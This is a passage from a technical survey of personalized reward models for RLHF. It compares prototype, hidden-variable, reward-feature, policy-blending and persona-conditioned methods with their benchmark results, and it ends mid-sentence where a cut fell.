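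r(x, y, u) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a)‖²

The function f is a neural network shared by all users, which places similar answers near each other. (The paper omits the minus sign and treats smaller values as better.) In PAL-B, each prototype k turns the prompt into a direction g_k(x), and the reward measures how well the answer lines up with the user's blend of directions:

r(x, y, u) = f(y) · (w₁g₁(x) + … + w_K g_K(x))

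This is the same as averaging the K prototypes' rewards using the user's weights, so PAL-B closely resembles methods that reweight shared reward features. Suppose one prototype scores a formal answer 1 higher than a casual one, and the other scores it 1 lower. For a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the formal answer scores 0.4 higher overall, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they pick it 60% of the time. MaxMin-RLHF would sort this user into the formal group and predict 73%.

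For a new user, PAL learns only the K weights and keeps the network and prototypes fixed. Before the user has made any choices, the system can start from the average weights of existing users.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear version of PAL-A, the number of choices needed from each user grows with K, the number of prototypes, but not with D, the length of the list of numbers that represents an answer. With five prototypes and a D of 4,096, this greatly reduces the number of choices each user must make. But it requires at least on the order of D² existing users to learn the shared parts from, which is about 17 million people in this example, up to a constant factor. With fewer users, each must make more choices to help learn the shared parts.

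On a dataset of Reddit summaries, PAL predicted 92.8% of choices by existing users and 91.6% by new users who had supplied ten comparisons each. An earlier personalized method scored 91.0% and 55.3%. That method treats all new users alike, so the 36-point difference for new users mostly reflects the value of adapting to them at all. The task was also easy, because the dataset's preferences had been rewritten so that a majority always liked longer summaries and a minority always liked shorter ones, leaving only one trait to detect.

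Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images. PAL beat the previous best model even with K = 1, which gives everyone the same reward, so the improvement can't have come from personalization. They suspect that strict instructions to annotators had made the choices uniform. When they tinted the images and simulated one group that liked red and another that liked blue, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a global reward model.

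### Variational preference learning: a hidden variable for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents variational preference learning (VPL), which describes each user by a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers, instead of using a list of types. A shared reward model takes z as an extra input, so the reward is r(x, y, z), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns rewards into predicted choices as before.

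A second network, the encoder, reads a handful of a user's preference pairs and produces a probability distribution q over possible values of z. The centre of q is the best guess about the user, and its width shows how uncertain the guess is. Training adjusts both networks to maximize

average log-probability of the user's choices − λ × KL(q, standard normal distribution)

The first term improves when z helps predict what the user chose. The second keeps q close to a fixed default so that the encoder doesn't infer too much from a few choices. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

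VPL adapts to a new user without retraining. The user answers two to eight survey questions, each a choice between two answers, and the encoder computes q from those choices. Because q includes a measure of uncertainty, the system can also pick the questions that would reduce that uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way matched the performance of random questions with half as many.

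Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on responses that GPT-4 had scored separately for helpfulness and honesty. One simulated user always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one, and the test left out pairs they agreed on. A global reward model was 49.8% accurate and VPL was 74.8% accurate. With four simulated users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. VPL kept an advantage when the researchers flipped a quarter of the survey answers, but lost it when they flipped half, because the survey answers then carried no information.

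Training a policy on these rewards is difficult because their scale can differ between users. A reward model can score two answers 100 and 50 for one user but 1 and 0.5 for another, and a policy trained on both will mostly be optimized for the first user. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to others, which always lies between 0 and 1.

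A more basic failure occurs when the reward model doesn't use z. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained VPL with newer language models and found that with four simulated users, the encoder gave everyone the same output at every setting of λ they tried. This is called posterior collapse. It can happen because the reward model can predict many choices from the text of the answers alone, and the penalty term is smallest when q stays at its default. With four users, VPL scored 57.0%, against 57.1% for a global reward model. With two users, the encoder did vary its output in some runs, but VPL scored only 62.4%, against 62.3% for the global model, so a hidden variable that differs between users isn't necessarily useful.

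Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning, creates an imaginary opposite of each user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair. A collapsed encoder gives the user and the opposite the same description, so the method penalizes this and pushes the two descriptions to be mirror images. Together with changes to the encoder and the reward model, it raised accuracy to 61.6% with four users and 63.3% with two. These scores are modest, given that each user follows a single fixed rule.

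Collapse is more likely when each user supplies little data. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that keeps choices on users' devices, where each encoder has only a small sample. The paper's solution replaces the fixed default with a mixture of other users' distributions and pulls each user toward one of several prototypes. These prototypes in effect reintroduce user types to compensate for the missing data.

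### Pairwise calibrated rewards: matching a population

Sorting users is impossible when a dataset records how people voted on each pair but not who they were. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, aim instead for a set of reward functions that disagree as often as people do. Each reward function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to one. The predicted share of people who prefer A to B is

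p̂ = the sum of α_j over all reward functions with r_j(A) > r_j(B)

The set of reward functions is pairwise calibrated if p̂, the total weight of the functions that rank one answer above another, matches p, the true share of people who prefer that answer. For instance, if 70% of people prefer answer A, functions that carry 70% of the weight should rank A higher. The set's error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of answers.

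Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close, since the number of reward functions needed for an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The practical method trains the reward functions one at a time, each on the error left by those before it, and readjusts the weights after each addition. On four datasets, two to four reward functions had a lower error than any single ranking could achieve. This measure puts a single ranking at a disadvantage because, for every pair, it predicts that either everyone or no one prefers a given option. If 60% of people prefer A, its error on that pair is at least 0.16. A Bradley–Terry model that predicts 60% has no error on that pair, but it still provides only one reward to train a policy on.

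A set of reward functions can match a population's votes without matching the types of user in it. Suppose half of all users prefer short answers and half prefer secular ones. Two equally weighted reward functions, one for short secular answers and the other for long religious ones, match both figures. So do one for short religious answers and one for long secular ones. We can't tell from the votes which combinations of preferences real people hold, so a reward function in the set may describe nobody, and we can't infer from a user's preference for short answers whether they want secular ones.

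Halpern and colleagues suggest three uses for the policies trained on these rewards. The system can present answers from all of them, separately or merged into one, draw a policy at random according to the weights, or pick the policy that best fits a preference the user has declared. A random draw represents the population, but only the third option steers toward an individual user. That option requires a description of each policy and a stated preference from the user, neither of which the training data provides.

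The vote shares may not even show that people hold opposing views. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when a split vote reflects lasting differences between people and when it arises because people were forced to choose but would have preferred another response, such as a tie.

### People the types leave out

Some users fit none of the types. A PAL-B model might have two prototypes, one that rewards short, blunt answers and one that rewards long, gentle ones to the same degree. If a user wants short, gentle answers, any weighting that favours short answers also favours blunt ones. Equal weights cancel out, so the model treats the user as having no preference about length or tone. More choices from this user won't help, because no set of weights describes their preferences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for people who lie outside the range its prototypes span,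 and propose adding prototypes as new users arrive. MaxMin-RLHF would place the same user in whichever group fitted slightly better. VPL has no fixed prototypes, but its encoder is trained only on past users and has to extrapolate to a combination it has never seen.

A minority can also be too small to form a type. One percent of the people who rated answers in PRISM is 14 people, who would supply about 270 comparisons in total at the median of 19 each. Splitting a large group in two will often improve the overall fit more than giving those 14 people their own reward model. MaxMin-RLHF raises the lowest reward among the groups its algorithm has found, so it can't protect a minority that the algorithm misses. Asking for more groups might reveal that minority, but it would leave every group with less data. Pairwise calibration has a similar limitation. Halpern and colleagues show how to guard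 against extreme views by removing reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. The test counts only how often a reward function disagrees, so it doesn't distinguish an extreme view from a harmless but unusual one.

Even when the algorithm finds the groups itself, a group's average may misdescribe its members. In the MaxMin example, answer C is worth an average of 1.5 to the larger group. That could mean 1.5 to every member, or 3 to half of them and 0 to the rest. MaxMin-RLHF treats the two cases alike, although 30% of all users get nothing from C in the second case. Demographic groups have the same weakness, and Halpern and colleagues point out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

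Individual adaptation avoids this by following the person's own choices, but it has far fewer choices to learn from. Suppose a group picks short answers 80% of the time and one member has picked them in three cases out of five. The estimate from the member's own choices is 60%, with a standard error of 22 points, so the group's figure could easily be the better guess. After 50 choices with the same split, the standard error is 7 points and the member's own rate is the better guess. PAL and VPL fall between these two approaches, since each learns from everyone what kinds of preference exist and uses the individual's choices only to place that person among them.

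## Reweighting shared reward features for each user

A system can do without types and prototypes altogether. It can describe every answer by a few numbers, called reward features, and let users differ only in how much they care about each one. The reward is then a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

A neural network shared by all users computes φ(x, y), a list of K features of answer y to prompt x. w_u is the list of user u's K weights, one for each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

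Suppose the network has learned two features that happen to track formality and warmth. Answer 1 is formal and cold, and answer 2 is casual and warm.

| | Formality | Warmth | Reward with weights (0.8, 0.2) | Reward with weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Answer 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

For the user with weights (0.8, 0.2), answer 1's reward is higher by 0.36, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a 59% chance that the user prefers it. For the user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the gap is −0.36 and the chance is 41%. Both predictions are close to 50% because the feature values are small. If the feature values were ten times larger, the same weights would give 97% and 3%.

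Most experiments on this approach test reward models, or policies steered by their scores. Two also compare it with context personalization.

### Learning the features from many users

Three teams proposed this design at about the same time in 2025, under the names LoRe, reward-feature models and PReF. The idea comes from recommender systems. In a table of film ratings with a row for each viewer and a column for each film, nearly every cell is blank. If taste in films depends on only a few things, the full table is roughly the product of two much smaller ones, which hold the viewers' weights and the films' features. A few ratings from each viewer can then be enough to fill in the rest.

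A table of features can't have a column for every possible prompt and answer, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a function. A pretrained reward model, which LoRe leaves unchanged, computes 4,096 numbers for each prompt-answer pair. LoRe learns a matrix that condenses these into K features and, at the same time, learns weights for every user in the training data. For a new user, it keeps the matrix fixed and fits only the K weights.

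This greatly reduces the number of weights to fit. A separate weighted sum of all 4,096 numbers for each of 1,000 users would need about 4.1 million weights. With five features, LoRe needs 20,480 numbers for the matrix and 5,000 for the users, and each new user adds five. Eldagla and colleagues later reported that a data-processing error affected the accuracies in the original paper, so those figures can't be used to judge how well the method works.

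Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, also retrain the underlying language model, which gives the model more freedom to find useful features. To test the method, they wrote 13 rules, each measuring one property of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, which makes 8,192 possible users. The reward-feature model learned from the users' choices without access to the rules. After ten choices from a new user, a version with 32 features predicted about 70% of that user's choices on unseen pairs.

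Two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance at predicting a user's next choice when given the same number of earlier choices in their prompts. Both models date from 2024, and the preference they had to infer from ten examples, a fondness for adverbs, is an unusual one. The comparison also doesn't show how well either model would write for a user whose history was in its prompt.

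Barreto and colleagues also refitted only the final layer of a global reward model to each new user, which did no better than using the global model unchanged. They attribute this to the model's features, which were learned from pooled choices and so miss what people disagree about. If half of users like formality and half dislike it, formality doesn't help predict the pooled choices, so training does little to make the model represent it. This is another reason to record who made each choice. The final layer probably also had far more weights than ten choices can determine, which may explain some of the failure.

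### Why a dislike needs a negative weight

LoRe requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to sum to one. The lowest possible weight on formality is therefore zero, which means the user doesn't care about formality. If two answers are equally warm but one is more formal, LoRe gives every user at least a 50% chance of preferring the more formal one, so it can't represent somebody who finds formality off-putting.

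One remedy is to learn an opposite feature that rewards informality. Eldagla and colleagues simulated users with opposing tastes and found that, with a single feature, non-negative weights gave 51% accuracy and signed weights gave 89%. With two features, non-negative weights also reached 89%. In principle, one extra feature is always enough, because K + 1 well-chosen features with non-negative weights can represent any preferences that K features with signed weights can. But training has to find those features, and if nobody in the training data disliked emojis, it may never produce the feature needed to describe a new user who does.

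Barreto and colleagues let each user's weights be positive or negative. They also suggest adding handmade features for agreed qualities such as safety and factuality. Unless the developer prevents it, a user's other features could outweigh the safety feature, or the safety feature could even have a negative weight.

### Features that have no name

We named the two features in the example formality and warmth for convenience. Training only requires the features to predict choices, and many different sets of features predict them equally well. Suppose we replace formality and warmth with their sum and their difference. Answer 1 becomes (1.1, 0.7) and answer 2 becomes (1.1, −0.5). If we also change the first user's weights to (0.5, 0.3) and the second user's to (0.5, −0.3), all four rewards stay the same, so we could not tell from any amount of preference data which pair of features is the real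 one.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), who present PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out that the same holds for any reversible mixing of the features. This also causes a practical problem, since training can make the features huge and the weights tiny, or the reverse, without changing any prediction. PReF therefore penalizes large user weights. It also starts training from a rough factorization of the table of recorded choices, because random starting points gave unstable results.

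Banning negative weights makes it more certain what each feature is, because it rules out some of the alternative descriptions. The sum and difference above, for example, would require a weight of −0.3 for the second user. A developer who allows negative weights to represent dislikes loses some of that certainty.

Neither choice ensures that a feature matches a human concept. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 read the highest- and lowest-scoring answers on each of PReF's main dimensions and suggest a label. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal", but the researchers had built the dataset from seven traits of that sort, so it already contained differences that could be named.

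The meaning of a label can also depend on who supplies the examples that define it. A common technique represents a concept such as confidence as the direction from texts that lack it to texts that have it. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write such texts from identical prompts for six concepts. The two models' directions for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.67, where 1 means identical, and their directions for repetition were opposite. A settings page that showed users their weight on "confidence" could therefore mislead them.

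### When adaptation is worth the data

Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a reward model's average error in training can differ from its error across the whole population. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. If m people make n choices each, then with 95% probability the difference for a given model is at most

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))]

where g is about 3.7. V_within measures how much the error varies between one person's choices, and V_between measures how much the average error varies from person to person. More choices per person shrink only the first of these. Suppose V_within is 0.04 and V_between is 0.01, and the developer can afford 10,000 choices:

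| People | Choices per person | Largest likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Even with unlimited choices from 100 people, the limit would stay at about 0.042. The formula favours asking as many people as possible one question each, but that would be a poor way to learn features, because a single choice can't show which of a person's tastes go together. The formula is better read as a reason to recruit more people once each has made a reasonable number of choices.

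A version of the limit that covers trained models grows with the variety of reward models that training can choose from. Letting a model treat users differently adds variety, so the model may need more data to reach the same reliability. Treating users differently raises the best possible accuracy only if they disagree. In the earlier 60/40 example, always predicting answer A is right 54% of the time, while predicting each group's favourite is right 92% of the time. In the simulations, the reward-feature model's advantage over a global reward model grew with the number of people in the training data and how much they disagreed.

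### Asking a new user the right questions

Suppose a new user has just chosen between answers 1 and 2. The features of those answers differ by (0.6, −0.6), so the choice is evidence about whether formality matters more to the user than warmth, but not about how much the two matter together. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (1.8, 1.2) both give a 59% chance of choosing answer 1, so asking about another pair like this one would not help tell these weights apart.

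PReF tracks which combination of weights the user's choices have left most uncertain. It works out what difference in features would test that combination, then has a language model generate two answers with roughly that difference. In the example, one answer in the next pair would be both more formal and warmer than the other. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

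Shenfeld and colleagues then tried PReF on 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF fitted the volunteer's weights to the first 15 choices. The other 15 choices were between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a version tailored to those weights. The tailored version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is one of the few tests in which real people judged answers written for them. The gain may not all come from personalization, since the volunteers may all have liked something that GPT-4o's ordinary answers lacked. Showing people answers tailored to a different volunteer would have helped to separate the effect of personalization from that of shared preferences.

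The comparison with context personalization used PRISM, whose participants had written instructions for their ideal AI. Given those instructions, the policy produced answers that beat non-personalized ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. However, language models simulating the participants judged the answers. PReF also needs several people's verdicts on the same pair of answers, which PRISM doesn't have, so Shenfeld and colleagues generated much of its training data with the same kind of simulation.

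PReF's features don't always generalize to new users. In a test by Lee and colleagues with sharply differing simulated users, PReF predicted 94% of choices by users in its training data but 81% of choices by new users. A global reward model predicted about 90% for both groups.

### Better starting weights

Fitting weights to a few choices works better from a good starting point. Suppose every user in the example starts with weights (0.5, 0.5), which give each answer a 50% chance of being picked. One step of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model to reduce its error, changes the weights by the step size times one minus the predicted probability of the user's choice (here 0.5) times the difference in features between the chosen and rejected answers. With a step size of 1, picking answer 1 moves a user's weights to (0.8, 0.2), and picking answer 2 moves them to (0.2, 0.8).

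*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-learning to train the starting weights so that such a step leads to good predictions. For each training user, the method takes one step from the shared starting weights using a tenth of the user's choices, then measures the error on the rest. It then adjusts both the starting weights and the features to reduce that error. Users whose choices are still hard to predict after the step count for more in this adjustment, so that training doesn't concentrate on people with common tastes.

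The gains over a global reward model are small. With the same pretrained model, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 64.9% on PRISM and from 67.8% to 68.8% on a dataset of Reddit summaries. (A newer pretrained model raised the method's scores to 65.3% and 69.6%.) When Cai and colleagues removed the meta-learning and fitted each user's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, which is worse than not personalizing. Using more than two features brought no noticeable improvement.

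### Keeping track of uncertainty

A single set of weights doesn't indicate whether it is based on three choices or three hundred. Variational reward factorization, by Lee and colleagues, instead represents each user as a probability distribution, as variational preference learning does. An encoder turns each of the user's past choices into a bell curve over possible tastes, then combines the curves, giving narrower ones more influence. Each reward feature also has a bell curve in the same space, and the feature gets more weight the closer its curve is to the user's in both position and width. The weights are always positive and sum to one, so the method, like LoRe, has difficulty representing dislikes.

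The method also makes predictions more cautious when the features favour different answers. It divides the reward gap by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of the gap across features, weighted by the user's weights. In the version of the example with numbers ten times larger, answer 1 scores 6 higher on formality and answer 2 scores 6 higher on warmth. For the user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the overall gap is 3.6 and s² is 23, so the adjusted gap is 1.1 and the predicted chance falls from 97% to 76%. One drawback is that predictions are just as cautious for a user who has made hundreds of consistent choices and firmly values both qualities, because s² measures how much the gap varies across features, not how much is known about the user.

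In tests by Lee and colleagues, the method scored 61.8% on PRISM and a global reward model scored 60.1%. Cai and colleagues used a much larger underlying language model, so their scores aren't comparable with these. Calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, improved more than the score did on PRISM, where the average mismatch fell from about 8 percentage points to 3. On Reddit summaries with more data per user, the mismatch rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2 points. Calibration matters when a system has to decide whether it knows a user well enough to adapt.

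### Blending policies instead of scores

Training a new policy for every set of user weights would take far too much compute. One alternative is to train a policy for each feature in advance and combine the policies for each user.

The drift-penalized objective used in reinforcement learning implies an exact way to do this when the weights sum to one. The ideal policy for a user with weights (0.8, 0.2) gives each answer a probability proportional to p₁^0.8 × p₂^0.2, where p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities under the two single-feature policies. If the formal policy writes a formal answer 90% of the time and the warm policy writes one 10% of the time, the blend writes one 79% of the time. But every single-feature policy has to run for every answer.

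In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead average the policies' parameters, which leaves a single model to run. They train one policy for each reward, all from the same pretrained model, then take a weighted average of each parameter across the policies. Neural networks are far from linear, so averaging their parameters might not produce a working model, and it fails for networks trained from scratch. It appears to work here because policies that start from the same pretrained model stay close to one another during training.

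To be useful, a blended policy should score at least as high on each reward as the original policies' scores averaged with the same weights. For example, if one policy scores 0.9 for completeness and another scores 0.3, an equal blend should score at least 0.6. Rame and colleagues found that this held when they trained a language model to summarize news, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Varying the blend gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as training a separate policy for each mixture of rewards. However, the rewards came from global reward models, and the experiment involved no individual users.

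*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to users' stated preferences. Each user chooses between simple and expert, concise and thorough, and friendly and unfriendly responses. The system has one policy for each option and averages the three that match the user's choices, so six policies cover all eight combinations. With ten pairs, 20 policies would cover 1,024 combinations. Adding a preference means training one new policy without retraining the others, as Jang and colleagues showed by adding sassy and sarcastic styles.

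The main alternative was a single policy trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written in the prompt. GPT-4 preferred the soups to this policy 53% of the time, but human judges preferred the single policy 56% of the time, so the soups' main advantage is that they take less compute to train. Jang and colleagues also tested context personalization, in which an untrained policy was given the preferences. The soups beat it 62.5% of the time with human judges and 55% with GPT-4. When GPT-4 instead judged which answer was better in general, ordinary training on a single reward did best, so tailoring made answers somewhat less helpful in general.

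In a personalized soup, users state what they want, so the system doesn't have to infer it. A developer could instead set the blend from inferred user weights, but only if those weights are positive and each feature has a trained policy.

### What each user costs

The table gives rough figures for models with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per number.

| What differs between users | Numbers per user | Storage for a million users |
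|---|---|---|
| Weights on 8 shared features | 8 | 16 MB |
| Blend of 6 shared policies | 6 | 12 MB, plus the 6 policies |
| Adapter with a shared half | 32,768 for each adapted matrix | 66 GB for each adapted matrix |
| Separate model | 8 billion | 16 million GB |

An adapter is a small correction to a model's large parameter matrices, written as the product of two thin ones. The figures assume rank-8 adapters and matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, and a large model contains many such matrices. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), all users share one of the two thin matrices and each user has their own version of the other, which halves the personal storage. The paper's personalized reward model correctly predicted 74.7% of choices between Reddit summaries, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method tested. An adapter can change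 how the reward model processes a text, whereas user weights can only rebalance existing features. An adapter also needs more data from each user because it has thousands of numbers to fit.

Fitting the weights takes little time. Lee and colleagues measured 83 to 114 milliseconds per user for LoRe, PReF and PAL, which fit them by gradient descent, and 0.6 milliseconds for their own method, which computes them in one pass. These times exclude running a language model over the user's past choices. For a million users, the totals would be about 30 hours and ten minutes. But a tenth of a second per user is short compared with the time a model takes to write a long answer, so the saving matters mainly for a system that updates the weights after every choice.

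Most of the computation happens when the system answers, particularly if it uses best-of-N sampling with many candidates. Sharing the features reduces this a little, but only when many people ask the same question. One run of the reward model yields all K features, so ranking the same candidates for another user takes only K multiplications per answer. A soup generates each answer once, with the normal amount of computation for one model. But users with different blends need different parameters, so a server can't answer them all from one copy of the model as it can when everyone shares a policy.

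## Conditioning a reward model on a persona or past choices

User weights, prototypes and hidden variables all describe a person in numbers. A developer can instead describe the person in words and add that text to the reward model's input, along with the prompt and the answer. The model's parameters are the same for everyone, so most of these methods need no training for a new user.

Many of the experiments below use a judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers or score each one. A judge can work without preference data and can explain its reasons. Information about the user goes to the model that scores answers, not to the policy that writes them, so the experiments test reward models, judges and similar rating predictors. None of them tests context personalization, where the policy receives the profile and may also become more agreeable because of it.

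### Four kinds of description

The easiest user description to collect is a set of demographic labels, such as "a woman, 40 to 44 years old, with a college degree". A self-description, like the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for their ideal AI, is more directly relevant to the user's preferences, but people leave out tastes they have never noticed. Past preference pairs can also go into the prompt, each marked with the answer the user chose. A language model can also read those pairs and write a persona, such as "prefers concise answers and distrusts unsupported claims".

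Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared three of these inputs, leaving out self-descriptions. They trained a language model to predict people's ratings of things like hate speech and moral dilemmas, then measured how much each input reduced its error on people who were not in its training data. Past ratings generally helped most. Written profiles inferred from those ratings kept over 70% of the useful information on the four largest datasets. Demographic labels helped little, except in a survey of American political opinion, where they included political affiliation.

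Because a description can change a reward model's score, *Personalized RewardBench* leaves the raw user profile out of its main comparison.

### SynthesizeMe: from past choices to a persona

A recorded choice doesn't include the reason for it. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers may like brevity or may have spotted a mistake in the longer one. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) notes that many personas can explain the same preference, so there is no correct persona to check an inferred one against.

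Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, check explanations against the user's other choices instead. Their method sets aside some of the user's preference pairs for validation and works through the rest as follows:

1. A language model reads a prompt and its two answers, with no information about the user. It writes an explanation of which answer the user might prefer and why, then makes a prediction. The system discards explanations that led to wrong predictions. A correct prediction can still rest on a bad explanation, so the system makes ten attempts with different random subsets of pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the validation pairs.
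2. The model turns the surviving explanations into a persona. Ryan and colleagues used an optimization program to improve the instruction for this step, using PRISM users, and found that the improved instruction also worked on another dataset.
3. The system repeats the first step with the persona in the prompt. It keeps the set of past choices, with their explanations, that best predicts the validation pairs.

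The persona and the selected examples together form the text that the judge reads about this user.

The validation step is a weak test when a user has made few choices. With three validation pairs, a worthless set of explanations would get all three right by chance one time in eight. If all ten attempts produced worthless sets and were independent, at least one set would get a perfect score 74% of the time.

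To test the method, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench (a different benchmark from Personalized RewardBench) out of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. They kept users with at least five preference pairs and prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as open to personalization. They also kept only pairs on which five judges strongly disagreed. This removes the easy cases in which one answer is plainly better, so the results may overstate how much personalization matters in everyday use. The test covered 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM users. These are the accuracies with Llama 3.3 70B:

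| What the model had | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographic labels | not available | 53.9% |
| Judge with persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned global reward model | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

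The full method beat the judge given no information by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.6 on PRISM. The judges' margins of error are about 4 and 1.2 points, respectively. The examples account for all of the gain, since the persona alone did no better than no information. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, benefited more from personas when it wrote them using an instruction optimized with the 70B model. The persona alone then raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.0% on PRISM.

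A global reward model fine-tuned on thousands of choices from the same datasets beat every judge, and adding a persona to it made a difference well within the margin of error. SynthesizeMe is therefore most useful to a developer who has no such data. It also improves by about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena with each additional preference pair from a user.

SynthesizeMe writes one persona per user, even though a person's preferences can change with the situation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to infer a persona for the current situation and turn it into a list of weighted scoring criteria. Training rewards the judge for picking the answer the user chose and for covering the criteria the user stated. The judge can then produce several sets of criteria for the same user, average their scores, and combine them with scores based on similar users' preferences. The paper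 reports an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods, plus about 3% from the averaging.

### PersRM-R1: reasoning from a writing sample

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single sample of the user's writing. Its reward model analyses the sample's tone, phrasing and structure, compares two candidate texts with it, and scores both.

The training data came from news articles, emails and essays by known authors. For each sample, the preferred text was either another text by the same author or the sample with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected text came from another author, or from a language model that wrote something loosely related or imitated the original author's style. A larger model wrote a comparison and scores for each pair, and the researchers dropped comparisons that favoured the wrong text. The reward model first learned to imitate the remaining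 comparisons. During reinforcement learning, it then received +1 for scoring the right text higher, 0 for getting the order wrong and −1 for a badly formatted response.

The 7-billion-parameter version picked the right text 93.8% of the time on news articles and 92.3% on kinds of writing absent from training, such as blogs and chat logs. Without this training, the same model scored 77.6% and 72.4%, and with imitation alone it scored 86.1% and 82.2%. Reinforcement learning also led the model to use criteria that were not in its training examples. For one author, whose essay on gender discrimination centred on working as a male secretary, it favoured essays that argued from a personal story.

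These accuracies are far higher than SynthesizeMe's because the task is different. The test measures whether a model can recognize an author's style, and how people write may be a poor guide to what they like to read. Someone who sends terse emails may still want a detailed answer about a medical diagnosis. The main test also used only five authors. Llama 3.1 70B scored 94.3% on news articles without special training, so PersRM-R1's main benefit is letting a much smaller model do nearly as well.

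### Matching answers to a target profile

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents few-shot comparative regression, in which a language model scores candidate answers on named attributes. The user's profile sets a target level from 0 to 1 for each attribute. For each attribute, the prompt gives the model a definition and five similar examples with known scores. The model then scores all the candidates together, with a written reason for each score. The system picks the answer whose scores are closest to the user's targets by Euclidean distance.

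For example, suppose a user wants a complexity of 0.25 and a verbosity of 0.5. An answer with scores of 0.25 and 0.25 is at a distance of 0.25, and one with scores of 0.75 and 1 is at a distance of 0.71, so the system picks the first. User weights can't represent this preference for moderate verbosity in the same way, because a positive weight on verbosity always favours the longer answer and a negative weight always favours the shorter one.

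Adams and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions with human-labelled answers. One used attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and the other used moral values such as care and authority. With Llama 3.3 70B, the method picked the answer closest to the target 68.4% of the time on the first set and 58.9% on the second. Giving a model the target in its prompt and having it choose an answer directly was less accurate, at 57.2% and 54.8%. Direct choice was especially inaccurate when the target was low on every attribute, because the models had a built-in bias toward answers with high attribute scores. Separating the scoring from the choice reduced this bias.

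The targets were constructed, not collected from real users. Some would make no sense as preferences. Given a target of zero for correctness, for example, the method would select a wrong answer. An advantage is that the system can score each answer once and reuse the scores for every user, since only the target changes.

### When the model misses which answer the user chose

Putting past pairs in a prompt helps only if the reward model uses the labels that mark which answers the user chose. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao et al., September 2026) tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels without changing the text of the answers. The test included only cases that the model had predicted correctly before the swap and in which the swap should reverse the correct prediction. A model that used the labels correctly would change its prediction every time. Reward models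 trained to use past pairs in context changed it in 14.05% of cases on average.

The models did make some use of the past pairs. On a dataset with two types of simulated user, adding the pairs raised one model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but the model got only 53% of unseen pairs right. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts, such as associating the questions in a user's history with particular preferences. Explicitly telling the models to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. It raised the share of predictions that changed from 7% to 9% on one dataset and lowered it from 21% to 8% on another.

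Their solution is test-time training, which makes a small change to the model's parameters for each user before it scores a new answer. The method represents each complete answer as a list of numbers, k, taken from inside the model. For each past pair, it updates a parameter matrix W:

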